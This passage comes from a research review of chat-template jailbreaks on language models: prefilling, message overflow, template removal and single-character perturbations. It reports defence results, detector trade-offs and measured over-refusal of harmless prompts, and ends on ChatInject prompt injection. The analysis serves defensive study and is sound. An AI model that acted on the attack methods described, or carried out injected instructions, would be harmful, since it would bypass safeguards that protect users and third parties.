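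The same experiments included a Mistral model adversarially trained against the suffix attack of Zou and colleagues. It scored only 6.00 on MT-Bench, and prefilling still worked 46.9% of the time, so a large loss of helpfulness doesn't guarantee protection. Other methods designed for attacks in the user's message have also had mixed results against prefilling. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) lowered the average success rate on five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, but the rate on Llama-3 stayed above 83%.

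### Where the loss comes from

The Vicuna experiment has no control run, so it doesn't show how much helpfulness was lost specifically to ChatBug resistance. A control would train a model on the same requests and refusals as the adversarially trained model, but in the normal format. Any loss that both models share would come from the extra refusal training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports this comparison for prefilling on four models. Each cell gives the prefilling success rate in per cent, then the MT-Bench score.

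| Model | No extra training | Refusal training | Refusal training with harmful openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 86.8 / 6.89 | 82.7 / 6.27 | 3.0 / 6.28 |
| Llama-2-7B | 30.1 / 5.09 | 64.5 / 4.82 | 0.2 / 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.8 / 6.55 | 91.0 / 5.33 | 0.6 / 5.40 |
| Gemma-7B | 17.5 / 5.40 | 10.0 / 4.47 | 0.2 / 4.53 |

Ordinary refusal training lowered MT-Bench scores on every model and did little against prefilling. On Llama-2, it doubled the attack's success rate. Adding harmful openings to the training nearly eliminated successful attacks, and on three of the four models the MT-Bench score was no lower than with ordinary refusal training. On Llama-2, it was 0.19 points lower. Most of the drop in MT-Bench scores therefore came from the additional fine-tuning on refusals. The same may be true of Vicuna, but the published runs are not enough to tell.

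Llama-3 was also tested on harmless requests that sound dangerous. It refused 39.5% of them after ordinary refusal training and 20.0% after training with harmful openings, so the model that resisted prefilling was less overcautious on this test. There is no figure for the original model, so the total increase in refusals is unknown.

The MT-Bench scores in this table are much lower than those in the circuit-breaker experiments, where the same original Mistral model scored 7.60 instead of 6.55. Only scores from the same experiment are comparable, so an unexplained change to one baseline is a problem. Two of the circuit-breaker scores that *Beyond Surface Alignment* lists for Llama-3 look like a copying error, because they are identical to the ones listed for Mistral. One is a general-knowledge score. The other is 42.84% on school mathematics problems, which would mean that the method nearly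 halved Llama-3's accuracy from 75.44%.

A more recent method trains the model to ignore the opening. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which first token the original model would choose without a supplied opening. They then trained the model to make similar predictions throughout a harmful opening, and mixed in some ordinary refusal examples. Before training, prefilling raised compliance by 52 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B and 36 on Gemma-3-27B. After training, it didn't raise compliance on either model. The Llama model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 59.4% to 58.6%. They tested only 50 requests, so they could easily have missed a success rate of a few per hundred.

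Three related methods failed in the same study because they compared the model's internal computations on the user's message with and without the attack. These models process text from left to right, so computations on the message can't depend on the opening of the reply, which comes after it. The two sets of computations were therefore identical, which left the training nothing to correct.

Developers can now train a model to resist prefilling in several ways, with a modest measured loss of helpfulness. They don't seem to have adopted these methods widely, since *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that even recent open-weight models remain susceptible.

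### Detectors

A service can also leave the model unchanged and use detectors to check its inputs and outputs. Jiang and colleagues expected detectors to work against ChatBug but didn't test any. They wrote that services used detectors less often than other defences because of delays and false alarms.

Zhang and colleagues later measured both problems. Llama Guard 4, a successor to the judge in the ChatBug experiments, caught 91.0% to 94.9% of harmful 500-token openings. It also flagged 13.2% of the harmless questions in MMLU, a rate that would be hard to accept in a general assistant. Checking a 10,000-token reply with a detector of this type took almost half a second. This is short compared with the time needed to write one, but the delays add up if the service checks repeatedly while the model is writing.

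Their own detector uses the chat template. At intervals during a reply, it inserts the control tokens that normally open the assistant turn, and a simple classifier reads the model's activations at that point. Refusal training teaches the model to decide just after these tokens whether to refuse, and apparently they prompt a similar assessment in the middle of an answer. On Gemma-2, the classifier caught at least 99.7% of the harmful openings and flagged at most 1.8% of the questions in any of seven ordinary benchmarks. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, however long the reply was.

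Detectors have become more common since 2024. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced classifiers that screen both requests and replies, but only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AdvBench covers a much wider range of harms.

A simpler filter, suggested in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), would reject any user message that contains control tokens, in line with Microsoft's earlier advice to developers. It wouldn't stop message overflow on a service that offers prefilling, because the attacker can use the prefill field to write the opening of the model's reply in ordinary words. Neither type of filter protects a downloaded model, because the person running it can switch the filter off.

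## Later evidence from newer models and commercial services

### Whether the template causes the weakness

The ChatBug paper's title calls the vulnerability "induced by chat templates". Jiang and colleagues' comparison of Vicuna and Llama-2 doesn't establish this, because the two models also had different safety training.

The causal claim may mean that a finished model relies on the control tokens when it refuses, or that training on one fixed template makes refusals fragile. Researchers can test the first by interfering with what the model computes at the control tokens. Testing the second requires training models in different ways and comparing them.

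In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined six finished models, including Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral. They focused on the control tokens between the user's message and the reply, written earlier as $e \oplus b \oplus r_2$, because the tokens before the message can't hold any information about it.

Leong and colleagues first measured attention. A model has hundreds of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and each head divides a total weight of one among the tokens it draws on. The researchers compared these weights for harmful and harmless requests of the same length, at the last position before the reply. On Llama-3-8B, the average weight on the message was 0.050 lower for harmful requests, and the weight on the control tokens after it was 0.045 higher. Llama-2 fits the pattern less well. Its weight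 on the message was 0.178 lower for harmful requests, but its weight on the control tokens was only 0.025 higher, and most of the remaining weight went to the first token of the sequence. Leong and colleagues suggest that heads put weight there when they have nothing useful to retrieve.

Attention weights alone don't show what drives a decision, so while a model processed a harmful request, they also replaced some of the values that its attention heads read with values from a harmless request. They then checked whether the model's final activations looked more like compliance, using a measure that distinguished harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy. Replacing the values at the control tokens had a large effect, even when limited to a few important heads. Replacing those at the message itself had much less effect on most of the models.

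The model often complied when the researchers kept the overwritten values in place while it wrote its reply. Success rates matched or exceeded those of three established attacks that work through the user's message. Llama-3 began one reply by mentioning "a simple math problem", apparently because information about the harmless request had leaked in, and then answered the harmful request.

This is good evidence that these models use the control tokens to decide whether to refuse, and it suggests why deleting them can be so damaging. It is weaker evidence that the template itself causes the vulnerability. The control tokens come right after the message, so they are the first place where the model can take the whole request into account. Without a template, it might do this at the last full stop. Leong and colleagues found a hint of this in Gemma-2-2B. When both requests ended in a quotation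 mark, the computations at that position also had a marked effect on refusal. Llama-3's behaviour in the ChatBug experiments points the same way, since it kept refusing under another model's template and complied only when there was none. Perhaps it needs some sign that a reply is about to start, and another model's control tokens can also provide one.

Leong and colleagues also tried to make refusals less dependent on these positions. They derived a detector for harmful requests from the control tokens, ran it while the model wrote its reply, and pushed the activations towards refusal whenever it fired. They tested this against PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request. PAIR's success rate fell from 94.3% to 11.9% on Gemma-2-9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% on Llama-3-8B. All the attacks in this test changed only the user's message, so the results don't show whether the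 method would stop either ChatBug attack. Leong and colleagues say that they demonstrated the problem in real models and do not claim that every safety-trained model has it.

### One added character

Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, found a related effect by accident. During another experiment, they mistakenly added a space to the end of Vicuna's template, where the reply begins, and the model stopped refusing. In the terms used here, this is message overflow where $s$ is a single character that expresses no agreement. They then tested 100 AdvBench requests on a range of models. The table shows some of the attack success rates, in per cent.

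| Model | Nothing added | Space added |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3 | 100 |
| Llama-7B | 1 | 92 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 21 | 58 |
| Qwen2-72B | 0 | 37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0 | 0 |

These rates rely on matching refusal phrases, as ASR-R does. Lin and colleagues checked 80 replies by hand and found that the method had classified 74 of them correctly.

They trace the effect to ordinary training text. Tokenizers usually merge a space with the word that follows, so a space is rarely its own token. When the tokenizer shared by Vicuna and Llama-2 was run on 10,000 samples of web text, 96% of the lone-space tokens it produced came before a number. After a lone space, a model may therefore predict a number, start a numbered list and skip the refusal. Vicuna began its response with a number 82% of the time when a space was added, and never when it wasn't. But this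 can't be the whole explanation, because ChatGLM never began with a number and still complied with 62 of the 100 requests.

Two commercial models behaved differently. A space had no effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and slightly lowered the rate on GPT-3.5. A single digit raised the rate from 0% to 28% on Claude and from 19% to 58% on GPT-3.5. A word of agreement raised the rate to 68% on Claude but lowered it to 14% on GPT-3.5.

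Llama-2 was unaffected by the added space, even though it uses the same tokenizer as Vicuna. Lin and colleagues noticed that Llama-2 normally starts its replies with a space, and guessed that it had learned this in fine-tuning. To test this, they trained two copies of Vicuna on the same 1,000 example instructions. For one copy, they put a space in front of each example, presumably at the start of the answer. The added space worked on 23% of requests to this copy and 99% of requests to the other.

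This experiment comes closest to isolating a cause of those described so far, because the two copies had the same starting model, examples and training method. It shows that the exact tokens a model sees around the start of a reply during training can determine whether a small change there breaks its refusals. However, the protection was narrow, and other punctuation marks still broke the protected copy's refusals.

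### What would isolate the cause

The wording of a template alone may also prompt refusals. A comment on the post *Base LLMs refuse too* describes a small test of Pythia-12B, a model with no chat or safety training. The model refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt only labelled the two speakers. It refused all of them when the prompt used Vicuna's introductory text, which describes a helpful and polite assistant, though many of the refusals were incompetent. Deleting a template with such an introduction therefore removes a description of how the assistant behaves as well as the control tokens.

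A proper test would start from one base model and train several copies on the same conversations and the same refusals. Copy A would always see one template, with no introductory text. Copy B would see a template that changed from example to example and was sometimes missing. If $a$ is the attack success rate, the effect of training on a fixed template would be

$$(a_A^{\text{none}} - a_A^{\text{template}}) - (a_B^{\text{none}} - a_B^{\text{template}})$$

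where "none" means a test without a template and "template" means a test with one the copy knows. Suppose that deleting the template raised the rate from 0% to 50% for copy A and from 0% to 10% for copy B. The fixed template would then account for 40 percentage points. The test should include harmless requests, since a copy that produces nonsense without a template would look safe. It would also need several training runs per copy to separate the effect from chance.

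Testing the same copies could show whether a fixed template matters for message overflow. It probably matters less, because any model that continues text can continue an opening that someone else wrote. The training methods described in the previous section stopped most prefilling attacks without changing the template, so a fixed template isn't enough to make a model vulnerable to them.

### Prefilling on recent open-weight models

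*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, a paper from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, reports the largest test of prefilling so far. The researchers tried 23 kinds of opening on 50 model configurations from six developers, using 179 requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The study avoids two of the problems with the ChatBug experiments. Two automated judges had to agree that a reply gave substantial help with the harmful request, and neither of them saw the attacker's opening, so the opening couldn't make a refusal look harmful. The researchers also stated how they counted repeated attempts. An uncensored model wrote five versions of each kind of opening for each request, and one success out of five was enough. Let $S(r,a)$ be 1 if any version of opening type $a$ works on request $r$, and 0 otherwise.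 For a set of requests $R$, the two main measures are

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_{a} \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} S(r,a) \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \max_{a} S(r,a)$$

The first measure is the success rate of the best type of opening. The second is the share of requests for which at least one type works, with $23 \times 5 = 115$ attempts per request. Because repetition alone can be enough to get a harmful reply, the researchers also sent each request 115 times without an opening. In this baseline test, DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful reply to 83% of the requests.

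Across six large recent models, openings that expressed generic agreement succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, and openings that also named the task succeeded 47.1% of the time. ChatBug similarly compared a fixed opening with a request-specific one, but the longer, request-specific opening often did worse. The new averages don't show which type works better on a given model, because effectiveness again varied greatly between models.

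Other openings succeeded much more often than simple agreement. The best single type succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and over 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. With all types available, the rate approached 100% on nearly every model. The Thinking version of Qwen3-Next was the most resistant, at about 32% for the best single type and 75% with all types available. But openings tailored to that model reached 54.8%, and 83.8% when the researchers also cut its reasoning short. Larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones from the same family.

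Many of these models write out their reasoning before the final answer, with control tokens to separate the two. This makes it harder to define a successful attack, because most of the reasoning models put the harmful content in the reasoning and then often refused in the final answer. The researchers counted this as success, which is sensible for open-weight models because whoever runs them can read the reasoning, but would make less sense for a service that hides it.

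The success of openings on GPT-OSS-120B depended heavily on their position. When the researchers placed them in the model's reasoning, all 23 types together succeeded on only 25% of requests, compared with at least 99% when they placed them in the final answer. The high GPT-OSS figures reported earlier all come from openings in the final answer. Placing openings there made the model skip its reasoning, which lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost every type of opening. This loss may matter little for requests that need only factual knowledge.

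People who download a model can also edit its parameters to remove refusals. In the FAR.AI tests, such "uncensored" versions of GPT-OSS and the two Qwen3-Next models complied with 78.2% to 98.3% of requests, roughly as often as the original models did under all the prefilling attacks combined. In an automated comparison, the prefilled answers usually rated higher for GPT-OSS, while the uncensored model's answers usually rated higher for Qwen3-Next. Resistance to prefilling would therefore make an open-weight model less convenient to misuse but wouldn't prevent misuse.

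Most of the study's requests were general questions that needed little reasoning, so the success rates may not carry over to difficult technical tasks. The researchers found a few errors when they checked the judges' decisions by hand, and they didn't verify whether the harmful answers were correct. A success rate near 100% after 115 attempts is weak evidence of how often a single attempt would work.

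### Newer models without their template

There is much less evidence about format mismatch on newer models. In one informal test of four small open-weight models, removing the template lowered the refusal rate from 100% to 60% on a Gemma-3 model with 1 billion parameters, and from 80% to 40% on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion. All the reported rates are multiples of 20%, so the test may have used as few as five requests. The test also measured only refusals, so, like ASR-R, it may count rambling as compliance.

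These results suggest that some small models still have the weakness, but they can't show how common it is. A test on the scale of the FAR.AI study would be valuable, particularly if it compared a missing template with a substituted one, since the two gave very different results for Llama-3.

### Changes to commercial services

Anthropic still documented prefilling as a feature in 2025. According to the release notes in Anthropic's *Claude Platform* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, does not support it. This rules out message overflow on this model through the official interface, but attacks through the user's message remain possible.

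The release notes don't give a reason for the change. Security is an obvious possibility, but there are others. A week earlier, Anthropic had made structured outputs generally available for several models. This feature makes replies follow a format the developer specifies, which had been one of the main ordinary uses of prefilling. In the later Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Anthropic also stopped developers from changing the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks its next token.

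The ChatBug results for commercial models are partly out of date. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, and the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that accepted raw text is also no longer available. The 2024 comparison of interfaces is therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI, Microsoft and Google accept today. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* reports that several commercial providers still supported prefilling in early 2026, though its attacks were on open-weight models.

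Restricting prefilling does not prevent ChatInject, a form of prompt injection in which a third party hides text that imitates template markers. An AI agent that reads the text may mistake part of it for a message from its user or developer. ChatInject targets the agent's ability to tell whose instructions it should follow, rather than the refusals that ChatBug targets. The injected task, such as sending a file to a new address, may look harmless, so a model that refuses every request in AdvBench could still carry it out.
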